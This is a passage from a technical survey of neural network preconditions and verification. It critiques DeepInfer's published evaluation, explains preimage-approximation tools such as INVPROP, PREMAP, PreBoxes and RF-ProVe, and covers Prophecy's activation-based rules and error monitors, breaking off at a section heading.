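Ahmed and colleagues designed this tree by hand, reasoning that more violations suggest a wrong prediction. It compares counts of features (L and M) with a count of violations across a whole dataset (V). On 153 test rows, one diabetes model produced 192 violations over eight features, an average of 24 per feature. With a validation set of similar size, V would be near 24, which L and M could never exceed because they are at most eight.

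A single new input can violate each bound at most once, so the published algorithm, taken literally, would label every such input "correct" once V reached 1. But the program labelled 43 of those 153 predictions incorrect, so it must apply the threshold differently.

### The published evaluation

Ahmed and colleagues tested DeepInfer on 29 small, fully connected networks, all binary classifiers for tabular data. Four predict diabetes, four house prices, twelve the behaviour of bank customers and nine credit risk. The largest has about 25,000 parameters. For the more accurate models, the paper reports an average recall of 0.98 and an F1 of 0.84. SelfChecker, which compares a network's hidden activations with those from training, scored 0.59 and 0.52.

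These figures look much weaker given that DeepInfer counts a correct prediction as a "positive". Recall is therefore the share of correct predictions that the tool accepts, so a tool that never raises an alarm has a recall of 1. In seven of the 29 rows of results, DeepInfer never raises an alarm. On the diabetes model PD4, for example, it accepts all 153 predictions, including the 42 wrong ones, and its F1 is 0.84.

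On the bank and credit models, DeepInfer was generally no more likely to flag wrong predictions than right ones. In the results for the bank model BM1, 1,044 predictions were wrong and 1,072 were right. DeepInfer flagged 60 of the wrong ones (5.7%) and 85 of the right ones (7.9%). Its F1 was 0.65, below the 0.67 that a rule accepting every prediction would have scored. It flagged right predictions more often than wrong ones on ten of the twelve bank models. Across all nine credit models, it flagged 22% of the wrong predictions and 22% of the right ones. It did best on two house-price models, where it flagged 18 of 145 wrong predictions and 2 of 147 right ones.

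#### The comparison with SelfChecker

SelfChecker's scores use the opposite definition of a positive from DeepInfer's in at least some rows. One credit model made 198 right predictions and two wrong ones. SelfChecker's entry for that model has two true positives and 198 true negatives, so a positive is a wrong prediction. DeepInfer's entry has the 198 right predictions as true positives.

Take the diabetes model PD2, for example. If SelfChecker's entry follows the same definition, both tools accepted all 153 predictions, yet SelfChecker's F1 is 0.00 and DeepInfer's is 0.79.

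SelfChecker was also poorly suited to these networks: it crashed on five and never produced a positive on fifteen others. Its developers told Ahmed and colleagues that they had tested it on image networks with more than eight layers.

The claim that DeepInfer is 3.27 times faster has better support, but the speedup varies with the data. By average run time, DeepInfer was about 5.5 times faster on the diabetes data, which have eight features, and 1.7 times faster on the bank data, which have 28. The average overhead of "0.22 seconds" is actually a ratio, meaning that checking the test data took 22% as long as training the model.

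#### The correlations

The paper also reports a correlation of 0.88 between precondition violations and wrong predictions, and one of 0.98 between satisfied preconditions and right predictions. Each data point is a pair of raw totals for one model. The bank test set has 2,116 rows and 28 features, which makes 59,248 checks per model, while the diabetes set has 153 rows and eight features, which makes 1,224. A bigger test set produces more violations and more errors, whether or not the two are related.

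Among the twelve bank models, which all use the same test set, the correlation between violations and wrong predictions is −0.38. Twelve models are too few to establish a negative relation, but the result does not support a positive one.

The paper's two main sets of results are also inconsistent. For PD4, DeepInfer labelled 37 predictions correct and 116 incorrect in one set, but accepted all 153 in the other. The number of accepted predictions differs between the two sets for 18 of the 29 models.

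### The attempt to reproduce the results

In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024) reran the code with help from both tools' developers. They reproduced the counts of labels and violations for the diabetes and house-price models, but not for the bank and credit models. Some scripts lacked a branch of the program that others had, and the credit scripts read precomputed values from a file. They couldn't reliably reproduce the results behind the recall and F1 figures.

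They also found that the published record of right and wrong predictions was incorrect for the bank models. On the same data, BM1 gets 1,713 predictions right and 403 wrong, which agrees with its stated accuracy of 81%. The published figures of 1,072 and 1,044 are close to what guessing would produce. The bank results above compare DeepInfer's alarms with this incorrect record, so they are evidence neither for nor against DeepInfer.

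The house-price results have a similar gap. Three of the four models have stated accuracies of 85% to 90%, but only about half their predictions are counted as correct in the results. The credit models, which the original paper lists as 99% accurate, were right on 67% of the test data that Pinconschi and colleagues prepared.

In the rerun, DeepInfer labelled 1,500 of BM1's 2,116 predictions incorrect. Even if those included all 403 real errors, at least 1,097 of the alarms were false, so DeepInfer wrongly flagged at least 64% of the correct predictions. On another bank model, it flagged nothing despite 17,090 violations.

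#### A new comparison on corrected data

Pinconschi and colleagues then prepared new training, validation and test sets and ran DeepInfer, SelfChecker and a third tool, Prophecy, on the same 29 models. They scored the tools with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when alarms are unrelated to errors. DeepInfer averaged 0.41, SelfChecker 0.33 and Prophecy 0.31, and the paper concludes that DeepInfer generally performs best.

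DeepInfer's detailed results contradict this. BM1 made 202 errors on the new test set, but the counts behind its coefficient imply 648 errors. Those counts match the paper's totals of errors and alarms only if "true positive" means a correct prediction that DeepInfer flagged. The table below sorts the counts that way and treats "uncertain" as an alarm. The last row comes from an image classifier.

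| Data | Models | Right predictions flagged | Wrong predictions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers | 12 | 48% | 49% |
| German credit | 9 | 54% | 39% |
| House prices | 4 | 40% | 15% |
| Diabetes | 4 | 40% | 34% |
| All tabular models | 29 | 48% | 47% |
| Small photographs | 1 | 49% | 76% |

On tabular data, DeepInfer's alarms were therefore no better than chance overall, and on house prices they fell mostly on correct predictions. The published coefficients are consistent with this interpretation. When the counts are mislabelled, alarms that are unrelated to errors and cover about half the inputs give a coefficient close to twice the model's accuracy minus one. For the bank model BM8, which is 82.0% accurate, the expected coefficient is 0.64 and the published value is 0.641. For BM10, which is 49.15% accurate, the expected coefficient is −0.017 and the published value is −0.016.

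Prophecy's results have the same mismatch. SelfChecker's results have a different one, since they list 538 wrong predictions for every bank model, although ten of the twelve models made only about 200 each. The averages therefore can't be used to rank the three tools.

The image result is more encouraging. DeepInfer originally could not run on images, partly because it had no rule for softmax, the activation function in the last layer of most multi-class classifiers. Pinconschi and colleagues changed it to skip unsupported layers and place the bounds on an inner layer instead of the pixels. On a network with 2.9 million weights, it then flagged 76% of the wrong predictions. It also flagged half of the correct ones, which would be too many for most uses, and a single network is weak evidence. Still, the contrast suggests that preconditions may work better on a network's internal values than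 on the raw features.

### What survives of the approach

The aim of deriving constraints from a particular model still makes sense. Two networks trained on the same table can use different features, as the copies with different random seeds did, and only an analysis of the weights can give them different preconditions. DeepInfer derives the preconditions once, after training and without training data, and then checks each input with one comparison per feature. In the new comparison, though, all three tools took roughly 3.5 seconds on the tabular models, so DeepInfer's speed is not much of an advantage at this size.

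For a single unit, we can repair this by picking a point where the score is exactly 0.95 and choosing the direction of each inequality from the sign of the corresponding weight. This gives a sufficient precondition. In a deep network, raising one feature can push one hidden unit up and another down, so that feature's inequality has no single correct direction. A guarantee then requires methods that follow whole regions of inputs through the layers.

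Ahmed's doctoral dissertation, *Design by contract for deep learning APIs and models* (2024), repeats DeepInfer's original claims and also uses the idea to rank features by what the trained model appears to assume about them. Developers can then find the less important features without retraining the model, and remove them. The dissertation reports that the technique identifies important features with high recall and is much faster than comparable tools. Ahmed's CV lists a paper on it as submitted in 2025.

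Ranking features is easier than judging single predictions. For a single unit, the entries of the pseudo-inverse are proportional to the weights. For example, weights of 2 and −1 give entries of 0.4 and −0.2. If all the features are on the same scale, the sizes of the entries therefore rank the features correctly by influence, even though the bounds derived from the entries are wrong.

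## Computing input regions with a proof

The preimage of a postcondition is the set of all inputs that the network maps to acceptable outputs. It is the weakest precondition, expressed as a region of the input space. DeepInfer approximated it with one bound per feature and gave no guarantee. Other tools follow whole regions of inputs through the layers, so they can prove how their result relates to the true preimage.

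### The exact preimage of a small network

*Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) uses a network small enough to solve by hand. It has two inputs between 0 and 1 and two hidden ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The first unit receives x₁, the second receives x₂ − x₁, and the network adds the two units' results, so its output is always the larger of x₁ and x₂. Suppose the postcondition is that the output is at least 0.7.

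Once we know which units are on, the network is a linear function. Since x₁ is never negative, the first unit passes it on unchanged, so only the state of the second unit matters.

| Second unit | Where this happens | Output | Acceptable inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | x₂ > x₁ | x₂ | x₂ > x₁ and x₂ ≥ 0.7 |
| Off | x₂ ≤ x₁ | x₁ | x₂ ≤ x₁ and x₁ ≥ 0.7 |

The inequalities in each row define a polytope, a shape with flat sides such as a polygon or a box. The preimage is the union of the two polytopes. It covers 51% of the square and forms an L along the top and right edges, so no single pair of bounds on x₁ and x₂ can describe it.

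The same procedure works for any ReLU network, but the number of on/off patterns soon becomes unmanageable. With k units there are 2ᵏ conceivable patterns, though not all of them occur. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit switches along a straight line, and k lines cut the plane into at most 1 + k + k(k − 1)/2 regions. The maximum is 4 regions for two units, 56 for ten and 5,051 for a hundred. Extra inputs raise the number steeply. The networks in the ACAS Xu benchmark, used for aircraft collision avoidance, have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units. The first layer alone can create almost 2.4 million regions, and each later layer can divide those further.

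In *PREMAP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an existing exact method on VCAS, a simpler collision-avoidance system whose networks have only 21 hidden units. The method described the preimage with 131 polytopes on average and took 6,363 seconds, or about an hour and three quarters.

### Why a fast exact method is unlikely

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) shows that listing all the safe regions of a network is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Computer scientists believe that counting solutions is harder than deciding whether one exists. The proof builds on an earlier result that counting a network's unsafe inputs is #P-hard, because a complete list of the regions would give that count.

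Approximate counting is hard too. Unless P = NP, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a constant factor of the true count. Random sampling gives a weaker guarantee. With 10,000 random inputs, we can usually estimate the acceptable share of a domain to within one percentage point, but we would almost certainly miss an unsafe region that fills a millionth of it.

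These results concern the worst case, so the exact region may still be easy to compute for a particular small network. *PREMAP* and competing methods instead approximate the preimage, either with a region that contains it or with one that lies inside it. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) starts from the same hardness result and uses approximate regions during training to find where a network meant to certify a controller's safety still fails.

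### Outer regions and INVPROP

An outer region contains the whole preimage, so it is a necessary precondition, and any input outside it violates the postcondition. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) computes such regions with an algorithm called INVPROP.

INVPROP searches for the smallest value that any acceptable input has in a given direction of the input space. In the example, the smallest value of x₁ + x₂ on the L-shaped region is 0.7, so every acceptable input satisfies x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.7. Each direction gives one such inequality, and together they enclose the preimage in a convex region. The best convex region here covers 75.5% of the square. It includes (0.5, 0.5), whose output is only 0.5, because a convex shape cannot have the L's inward corner.

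Finding the exact minimum is intractable for large networks, so INVPROP computes a lower bound on it by linear relaxation. If a ReLU unit receives a number z between −1 and 1, its output is at most (z + 1)/2. Replacing the second unit with this line gives an output of at most (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, and the inequality becomes x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.4. Every acceptable input still satisfies this inequality, but it excludes less of the input space.

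Narrower ranges for the hidden units give tighter lines. Ordinary verification tools compute these ranges forwards from a small set of inputs. Here the inputs may lie anywhere in the domain, so the forward ranges are very wide. INVPROP also uses the postcondition to narrow them, and repeats the calculation because narrowing the range in one layer can narrow the ranges in all the others.

In one test, Kotha and colleagues looked for the starting states from which a controlled object would reach an obstacle ten steps later. INVPROP took 18 seconds and returned a region 1.46 times as large as the true one. The earlier tool ReBreach-LP took 43 seconds and returned a region about 4,000 times too large. Because the postcondition describes the failure, the outer region contains all the dangerous states, and starting outside it is a sufficient precondition for avoiding the obstacle at that step.

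They also examined a classifier with two-dimensional inputs and an extra output for unfamiliar data, to see which inputs it treats as familiar. A single convex region had 4.39 times the true area. Splitting the input space into four parts reduced this to 1.14 times in 12 seconds. This analysis can reveal that a detector accepts inputs far from its training data, including inputs no tester thought to try, but the demonstration so far covers only two dimensions.

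### Inner regions and PREMAP

An inner region contains only acceptable inputs, so it is a sufficient precondition. PREMAP can compute both inner and outer regions, and inner regions are more useful for deciding when to rely on a network.

For an inner region, PREMAP needs a line below the ReLU instead of above it. The line αz works for any α between 0 and 1. The output of the example network is then at least (1 − α)·x₁ + α·x₂. Setting α = 0 guarantees that x₁ ≥ 0.7 is enough, and setting α = 1 guarantees that x₂ ≥ 0.7 is enough. Each of these regions covers one arm of the L, and values of α in between cover less. PREMAP adjusts α by gradient descent to make the region as large as possible.

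To cover more inputs, PREMAP splits the problem and computes a separate region for each part. It can halve the range of one input variable or divide the inputs by whether a hidden unit is on or off. The table compares the results for the example.

| Region | Share of the square | Size relative to the preimage |
|---|---|---|
| Exact preimage | 51% | 100% |
| Outer, from the relaxed inequality x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.4 | 92% | 180% |
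| Outer, best convex region | 75.5% | 148% |
| Inner, no splitting | 30% | 59% |
| Inner, x₁ split at 0.5 | 45% | 88% |
| Inner, second unit split | 51% | 100% |

Splitting on the unit is exact here because no relaxation is needed once we know whether the unit is on. In a deeper network, one split settles only one unit, and the boundary between on and off is usually bent, so PREMAP has to cut along a linear approximation. Zhang and colleagues found that input splits work better when there are few features, since one cut can settle many units at once. With hundreds of features, unit splits are the only practical choice.

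At each step PREMAP picks the part with the largest gap between the preimage and the region found so far, as estimated from random samples. The estimate affects only where PREMAP works next. Every inner polytope has a proof that all its inputs are acceptable, so a user can stop the program at any time and keep a valid result. The published coverage, the share of the preimage's volume that the region contains, is also a sampling estimate.

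On VCAS, PREMAP covered 90.8% of the preimage with 15 polytopes in 10.8 seconds. For a controller with two layers of 256 units, it needed 677 polytopes and 590 seconds to cover 75%. Outer regions took less time to compute. On a pole-balancing controller, PREMAP found an outer region 1.24 times the true size in 6 seconds, while an updated INVPROP took 225 seconds to find one 1.12 times the true size.

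For images, Zhang and colleagues took one handwritten digit and asked which small changes to its pixels leave the classification correct. When each pixel could change by up to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, two polytopes covered every possible change. At 0.09, PREMAP needed 563 polytopes and six minutes to cover 75%. The resulting precondition applies only to altered copies of that one image, not to other handwritten digits.

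### Guessing and checking boxes with PreBoxes

A list of several hundred sloping polytopes is hard for an engineer to read. *Synthesizing Boxes Preconditions for Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) restricts the answer to boxes, which give each feature a lower and an upper bound. Its tool, PreBoxes, generates candidate boxes with little computation and then uses an existing verifier to prove them correct.

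1. PreBoxes adds layers to the network that turn the postcondition into a single score, which is positive when the postcondition holds and negative when it fails. This allows postconditions that combine several inequalities with "and" and "or".
2. It divides the input domain into a grid of small boxes.
3. It runs the network on points along the edges of each box. A single negative score proves that the box contains an unacceptable input, so PreBoxes discards it. If every score is positive, the box becomes a candidate.
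4. It merges neighbouring candidates into larger boxes, to reduce the number of proofs.
5. It sends the merged boxes to the verifier, starting with those that contain the most small boxes. If a box passes, the smaller candidates inside it need no separate check.
6. It samples points inside the boxes that failed or ran out of time. If enough of the points are acceptable, it divides the box more finely and repeats the process.

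In the L-shaped example, a grid of 16 boxes leaves seven candidates along the top and right edges. PreBoxes can merge them into two long boxes, x₁ ≥ 0.75 and x₂ ≥ 0.75, which both pass and cover 86% of the preimage. Repeating the process would not add the missing strip between 0.7 and 0.75, because step 3 discarded the grid boxes that contain it and step 6 returns only to candidates that reached the verifier. A finer starting grid would recover more of the strip, but the number of grid boxes grows exponentially with the number of features.

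#### Results on CartPole, ACAS Xu and NN4Sys

Liu and colleagues compared PreBoxes with PreimageAppro, an earlier version of PREMAP. CartPole is a pole-balancing task in which the network decides whether to push a cart left or right.

| Task | PreBoxes coverage | PreBoxes time | PreimageAppro coverage | PreimageAppro time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, push left, large domain | 80.5% | 21 s | 0% | 2,131 s |
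| CartPole, push right, large domain | 78.2% | 16 s | 0% | 2,692 s |
| CartPole, push left, small domain | 60.2% | 81 s | 75.2% | 81 s |
| CartPole, push right, small domain | 33.5% | 20 s | 75.4% | 20 s |
| ACAS Xu, eight cases | 5–34% | 600 s limit | 0% in five cases, 50–63% in three | 600 s limit |

PreBoxes is more dependable on large domains, but PreimageAppro finds more when it works. On ACAS Xu, PreBoxes did better in the five cases where PreimageAppro found nothing and much worse in the other three.

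The CartPole results also show a weakness of measuring coverage by volume, which counts every possible input equally, even those users will rarely meet. The large domain has 401,280 times the volume of the small one, because it allows speeds up to 100 instead of 1. A region could therefore cover 80% of the acceptable volume in the large domain and still miss the small domain entirely. If a working cart spends nearly all its time at low speeds, the lower coverage figures for the small domain matter more.

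Two other competing methods, Uniform and NonUniform, grow a box around each of many starting inputs. On ACAS Xu, the boxes from PreBoxes were on average 1.6 to 2 times as wide as theirs in the six cases where a comparison was possible. But that average adds up the widths of unlike features. One input runs from 0 to 60,760 and two others are angles between −π and π, so the average barely reflects the angles. PreBoxes has a clearer advantage in its verification step. On a small test network, Liu and colleagues saw that one of Uniform's boxes crossed several decision boundaries, so it was not a sufficient precondition.

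PreBoxes also handled harder postconditions on ACAS Xu, such as "the score for 'clear of conflict' is not the lowest". It ran for an hour on each of eight cases over the full domain and covered between 0.8% and 46.9% of the preimage.

NN4Sys contains networks that estimate how many rows a database query will return. They have up to 2,048 units, including some sigmoids, and the other tools in the comparison could not handle them. With four inputs free to vary, PreBoxes covered 99.9% of the preimage for one network in 9 seconds. With six, it covered 93.1% in 183 seconds. For a second network, going from four to six inputs reduced coverage from 70.1% to 55.2% and increased the time from 151 to 1,776 seconds. NN4Sys is still part of the field's annual contest (*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

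### Regions with a statistical guarantee

Proofs are the slow part of these methods. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with sampling. Its tool, RF-ProVe, runs the network on 20,000 random inputs to label each as acceptable or not, then trains a collection of decision trees to separate the two groups. Each tree divides the domain into boxes, and a box becomes a candidate if every sample in it is acceptable.

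RF-ProVe then tests a candidate box with new random points from inside it. If less than 99.5% of the box were acceptable, the chance that n points all pass would be below 0.995ⁿ, which falls under one in a thousand at n = 1,379. If all 1,379 points pass, the tool accepts the box with 99.9% confidence that at most 0.5% of its volume is unacceptable. The calculation uses only the network's outputs, so it does not depend on the network's size or type.

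The table compares the number of polytopes or boxes, the coverage and the time. ε-ProVe is the group's earlier statistical method. The last two tasks are landing a spacecraft and steering an aircraft.

| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 15, 90.8%, 12.8 s | 122, 90.5%, 0.65 s | 15, 90.5%, 0.3 s |
| Cartpole | 66, 75.5%, 32 s | 72, 76.5%, 2 s | 22, 76.8%, 4.5 s |
| Lunarlander | 97, 75.1%, 85 s | 440, 76.5%, 12 s | 42, 75.6%, 59 s |
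| Dubinsrejoin | 1,002, 78.7%, 656 s | 4,929, 85.0%, 260 s | 136, 90.1%, 66 s |

RF-ProVe gives the shortest descriptions, and on the last task it was the only method to reach the 90% target. ε-ProVe was faster on Cartpole and Lunarlander but produced many more boxes. The measured error of RF-ProVe's regions was between 0.06% and 0.3%, within the guaranteed limit. Without the fresh samples, the error rose to about 3.5% on the last two tasks.

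The guarantee is weaker than the paper suggests because it holds for one box at a time, and a run may test hundreds. Among 1,000 boxes that all fall just short of the standard, about one would pass by chance. The proof applies the single-box result to the whole collection without correcting for this. The correction would take little computation, since testing each box with about 2,760 points would give 99.9% confidence in all 1,000 at once.

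RF-ProVe also skips the test on fresh points if a box already contains enough acceptable training samples. Those samples are not an independent check, because the box was fitted around them because they were acceptable. Testing every box on fresh points would fix this problem too.

Even a valid guarantee of this kind allows errors that a proof would exclude. The unacceptable 0.5% may all lie in one part of the input region, and an operator who often works there would encounter it every day.

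### Faster proofs and the largest networks

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and Kwiatkowska, 2025) improves PREMAP while keeping its proofs. After splitting on a unit, the new version also tightens the ranges of units in earlier layers, and it chooses the unit whose split should remove the most uncertainty. On VCAS, the average time fell from 5.6 to 0.16 seconds. On Lunarlander, the new version reached 75% coverage in 37 seconds, while the old one reached 57% by the ten-minute limit.

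This comparison limited both versions to unit splits, which puts the old version at a disadvantage on control tasks. On Dubinsrejoin, the old version covered nothing in ten minutes and the new version covered 21%. Zhang and colleagues had reached 75% in about the same time by splitting inputs instead.

The gains on images are more important. Björklund and colleagues placed a patch of between 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 pixels on pictures of traffic signs and let its colours vary freely. For a convolutional network, 342 of the 500 cases were too hard to solve in one step. Within ten minutes, the new version finished 185 of them and the old one finished 54.

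Hjort and Rezine worked on ordinary verification, which checks a given region instead of finding one, but their idea of using sloping cuts could also help find regions. They show that, for an example network, repeatedly halving the range of one input can never prove that the output is at most 1, but one cut along the line x₂ = x₁ is enough because it settles the second unit. Their tool DCut makes such cuts. In 93.5% of cases on ACAS Xu, it needed fewer subproblems than a tool that only halves ranges, but it was faster in only 11.6% because each cut requires solving extra optimization problems.

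| Method | Largest network with a computed region | What could vary |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 21 hidden units | Three flight measurements |
| INVPROP, PREMAP and RF-ProVe on control tasks | Two layers of 256 units | Measurements of an aircraft's state |
| PREMAP on images | Six layers of 100 units | Small changes to every pixel of one digit |
| PreBoxes | Up to 2,048 units | Four to six features of a database query |
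| PREMAP, improved version | Convolutional, with 28,800 units in the first layer | A patch of up to 36 pixels in one picture |

INVPROP has also helped verify an object detector with 167,000 units, but that test only checked whether small changes to given images could alter the result and did not compute a preimage. Björklund and colleagues leave transformers, the type of network behind current language models, for future work.

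### Preconditions against numerical failure

Besides giving wrong answers, a network can fail numerically. Dividing by zero or taking the logarithm of a negative number may produce "not a number", which every later layer then passes on. For this kind of failure, the postcondition is that no operation fails, and the precondition is the set of inputs for which this holds.

For example, eᶻ is too large to represent in standard 32-bit arithmetic when z is above about 88.7. If a layer computes z = 2·x₁ + 3 and then eᶻ, the precondition is x₁ ≤ 42.8. If it instead takes the logarithm of x₁ − x₂, the precondition is x₁ > x₂. We can find both by substitution, as Dijkstra did for programs, but in a deep network the value passed to the exponential or logarithm may depend on every input and weight.

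*Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects* (Li et al., 2023) automates the search with a tool called RANUM, which computes the range of values that each operation can receive. If the range includes values that would cause a failure, RANUM looks for narrower limits on the inputs or weights that exclude those values.

These preconditions are easier to specify than those for a class or a score, because everyone agrees that "not a number" is an unacceptable output, and nobody has to choose a threshold or know the true label. But they exclude very few inputs, and most wrong predictions occur without any numerical failure.

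### A proof about the output is not a proof of accuracy

Every region in this section describes what the network outputs, which may be wrong. Suppose that in the L-shaped example an output of at least 0.7 means "yes", but the right answer is "yes" only when x₁ is at least 0.7. The network then provably classifies (0.1, 0.9) as "yes", which is incorrect. The preimage covers 51% of the square, and inputs that should not be "yes" make up 21 of those percentage points. The network would therefore misclassify 41% of inputs drawn at random from the preimage, even though that region is exact and fully proved.

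For a single input, as with DeepInfer, running the network is usually simpler than computing a region. Regions are useful for questions about many inputs at once, such as which flight conditions lead to a given advisory, or which of two networks behaves acceptably over more of its domain.

A region certifies accuracy only if the postcondition specifies the right answer. Zhang and colleagues give an example from VCAS in which one aircraft is climbing, the other is below it and descending, and the right advisory is "clear of conflict". In 5.6 seconds, PREMAP found an inner region that covers 90.8% of this scenario and where the network always gives that advisory. The network may also be right in the remaining 9.2%, but the proof does not cover it.

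Rules like this exist for collision avoidance because engineers can work out the correct advisory from positions and speeds. Nobody has a comparable formula for deciding whether an image shows a stop sign. For images near a labelled photograph, the postcondition "the class stays the same" can substitute for correctness, provided the label is right and the allowed changes do not turn the sign into a different one.

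## Reading preconditions from hidden activations

For an image classifier, a precondition on single pixels would be unreadable, because a single pixel's value has no stable meaning. Preconditions on hidden layers are easier to read, because the later layers respond to features the decision depends on. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) treats a high-level feature as present when a ReLU unit near the output is on and absent when it is off. DeepInfer's one encouraging result also came from bounds on an inner layer.

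A condition on activations can be a rule that implies a postcondition, or it can describe what the activations looked like during training, so that a monitor can flag anything different.

### Rules in a small network

In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) looked for patterns of on and off units that guarantee a chosen output. Their worked example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLU units each, and a score for each of two classes.

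| Layer | Unit | Number the unit receives |
|---|---|---|
| First | A | x₁ − x₂ |
| First | B | x₁ + x₂ |
| Second | C | 0.5·A − 0.2·B |
| Second | D | −0.5·A + 0.1·B |

Class 1 scores C − D and class 2 scores D − C. If C is on and D is off, class 1 must score higher, so this pattern is a sufficient precondition for the postcondition "the predicted class is 1".

"A on, B off" also guarantees class 1, because C then receives a positive number and D a negative one. This rule holds when x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, which defines a single convex region of inputs. The second-layer rule covers more inputs. At (3, 1), for example, A is 2 and B is 4, so the first-layer rule does not hold, but C is 0.2 and D is off.

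In a large network, a pattern that fixes every unit up to some layer may hold for only one training input and a few near copies of it. A pattern on a single later layer can group inputs that have different pixels but that the network processes similarly. If that layer is too close to the output, however, the pattern merely restates the postcondition.

### How Prophecy finds and proves rules

This work led to a tool called Prophecy. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes the current version, which learns rules from data and can then try to prove them.

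1. The user chooses a layer and a postcondition, such as "the network correctly predicts 5".
2. Prophecy runs the network on many inputs and records the layer's activations, either as numbers or as on/off states. It labels each input by whether the postcondition holds.
3. It fits a decision tree, which predicts the label by asking a series of yes/no questions about single units. Each path through the tree ends in a leaf and amounts to a list of conditions.
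4. It keeps the pure leaves, where all the training inputs have the same label, and turns each path to such a leaf into a rule.
5. It tests the rules on held-out data.
6. If the user wants a proof, it passes the rule that covers the most training inputs to Marabou, a program that proves properties of neural networks.

The tool was applied to a small network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. In the table, precision is the share of inputs satisfying a rule whose true label matches the rule's label. Recall is the share of inputs with that label that satisfy the rule.

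| Label | Units in the layer | Training images covered | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified 2 | 32 | 917 | 94.66% | 18.44% |
| Correctly classified 5 | 10 | 4,332 | 100% | 78.18% |
| Misclassified digit | 32 | 54 | 80% | 30% |

All three rules had 100% precision on the training data because Prophecy keeps only pure leaves. Precision fell on test data, which shows why step 5 matters.

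Low recall causes false alarms with the first rule and missed errors with the misclassification rule. If a monitor accepted a predicted 2 only when the first rule held, it would flag more than 80% of the correctly classified 2s. On a test set with 40 errors, a monitor using the misclassification rule would catch 12, miss 28 and raise three false alarms. Prophecy can find several rules for the same label, and a usable monitor has to combine them.

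The rule for digit 5 looks by far the best, but it comes from the network's last layer, which has one unit per digit. It requires unit 5 to be above 2,202.6 and sets upper limits on the other nine, so it is nearly equivalent to the network predicting 5 with a high score. Even so, it doesn't quite guarantee that prediction. The limit on unit 9 is 2,664, so an image with unit 5 at 2,300 and unit 9 at 2,600 could satisfy the rule while the network predicted 9.

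#### What the proof covers

Prophecy avoids this gap by proving a narrower claim than the rule. It finds the smallest and largest values of each pixel and each unit in the layer across the training images that satisfy the rule. Marabou then searches within those ranges for an input that gives another class a higher score. The proof succeeds if Marabou finds no such input for any other class.

For digit 5, Marabou finished in 15 seconds. For digit 2, it ruled out the digits 4 to 9 but ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3, and the whole process took 20 minutes.

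When a proof fails, Prophecy shrinks the region. It first fixes the layer's values to those of one training image, and if that also fails, it fixes the pixels too. The last step always succeeds because it only checks the network's output on an image the network has already processed. "Proved" can therefore refer to anything from a region around thousands of images to a single known case, so a user needs to know which step produced the proof.

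Proving that a model's output is correct is harder than proving that it predicts a particular class. Gopinath and colleagues also tried a network that estimates the noise made by an aircraft wing section, where the label was whether the error stayed below 0.192. Marabou could not check that condition throughout a region, since nobody knows the true noise level for every possible input. Gopinath and colleagues replaced it with the condition that the output stays near the range of outputs seen in training, which a wrong estimate can also satisfy.

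### Rules from a vision-language model

Prophecy's largest test used CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. CLIP sorted 5,173 pictures into cars and trucks with 98.12% accuracy. The researchers recorded 263,168 activations from one layer for each of the 97 pictures it got wrong and for each of 400 it got right. Prophecy extracted rules from these activations in 81 seconds.

The rule for correct classification, one of the rules that the paper says "show potential", had a test precision of 66.99% and a recall of 69%. A rule that accepted everything would have a slightly higher precision, 67.1%, because the published percentages imply a test set of 100 correct and 49 wrong classifications.

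| Rule | Correct pictures that satisfy it | Wrong pictures that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct classification | 69 of 100 | 34 of 49 |
| Misclassification | 7 of 100 | 4 of 49 |

Neither rule separates correct classifications from incorrect ones. In a second experiment, with separate labels for cars and trucks, the rules for errors caught one of 21 misclassified cars and three of 28 misclassified trucks. This is probably because Prophecy had only 348 training pictures. With over a quarter of a million activations to choose from, a decision tree can find thresholds that happen to separate so few examples. The experiment shows that the software can handle a model of this size, but the rules don't reliably predict when CLIP fails.

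### Prophecy as a monitor

For monitoring, Prophecy labels the training inputs by whether the network classified them correctly, then fits a decision tree to the activations at each of several layers. Each tree predicts whether the network classifies a new input correctly, and Prophecy returns the majority prediction, or "uncertain" if the trees tie.

Pinconschi and colleagues tested Prophecy on the same models as DeepInfer. For the network that classifies small photographs, they report that Prophecy caught 4.89% of errors, or 73.96% after they balanced the correctly and incorrectly classified examples in Prophecy's training data. A network makes few errors on its own training data, so without balancing, the trees have few examples of failure to learn from.

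Those percentages rest on the mislabelled counts described earlier. Sorting Prophecy's counts the same way as DeepInfer's gives the following rates.

| Data | Right predictions flagged | Wrong predictions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, unbalanced | 1% | 10% |
| Small photographs, balanced | 19% | 73% |
| All 29 tabular models | 17% | 47% |

The correction changes little for the photographs, but it reverses the published ranking for the tabular models, because DeepInfer flagged right and wrong predictions at almost the same rate. More than half of the errors that Prophecy caught came from two bank models that were right only about half the time. Without those two, Prophecy still gave a weak but real signal, flagging 14% of right predictions and 32% of wrong ones.

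### Storing on/off patterns

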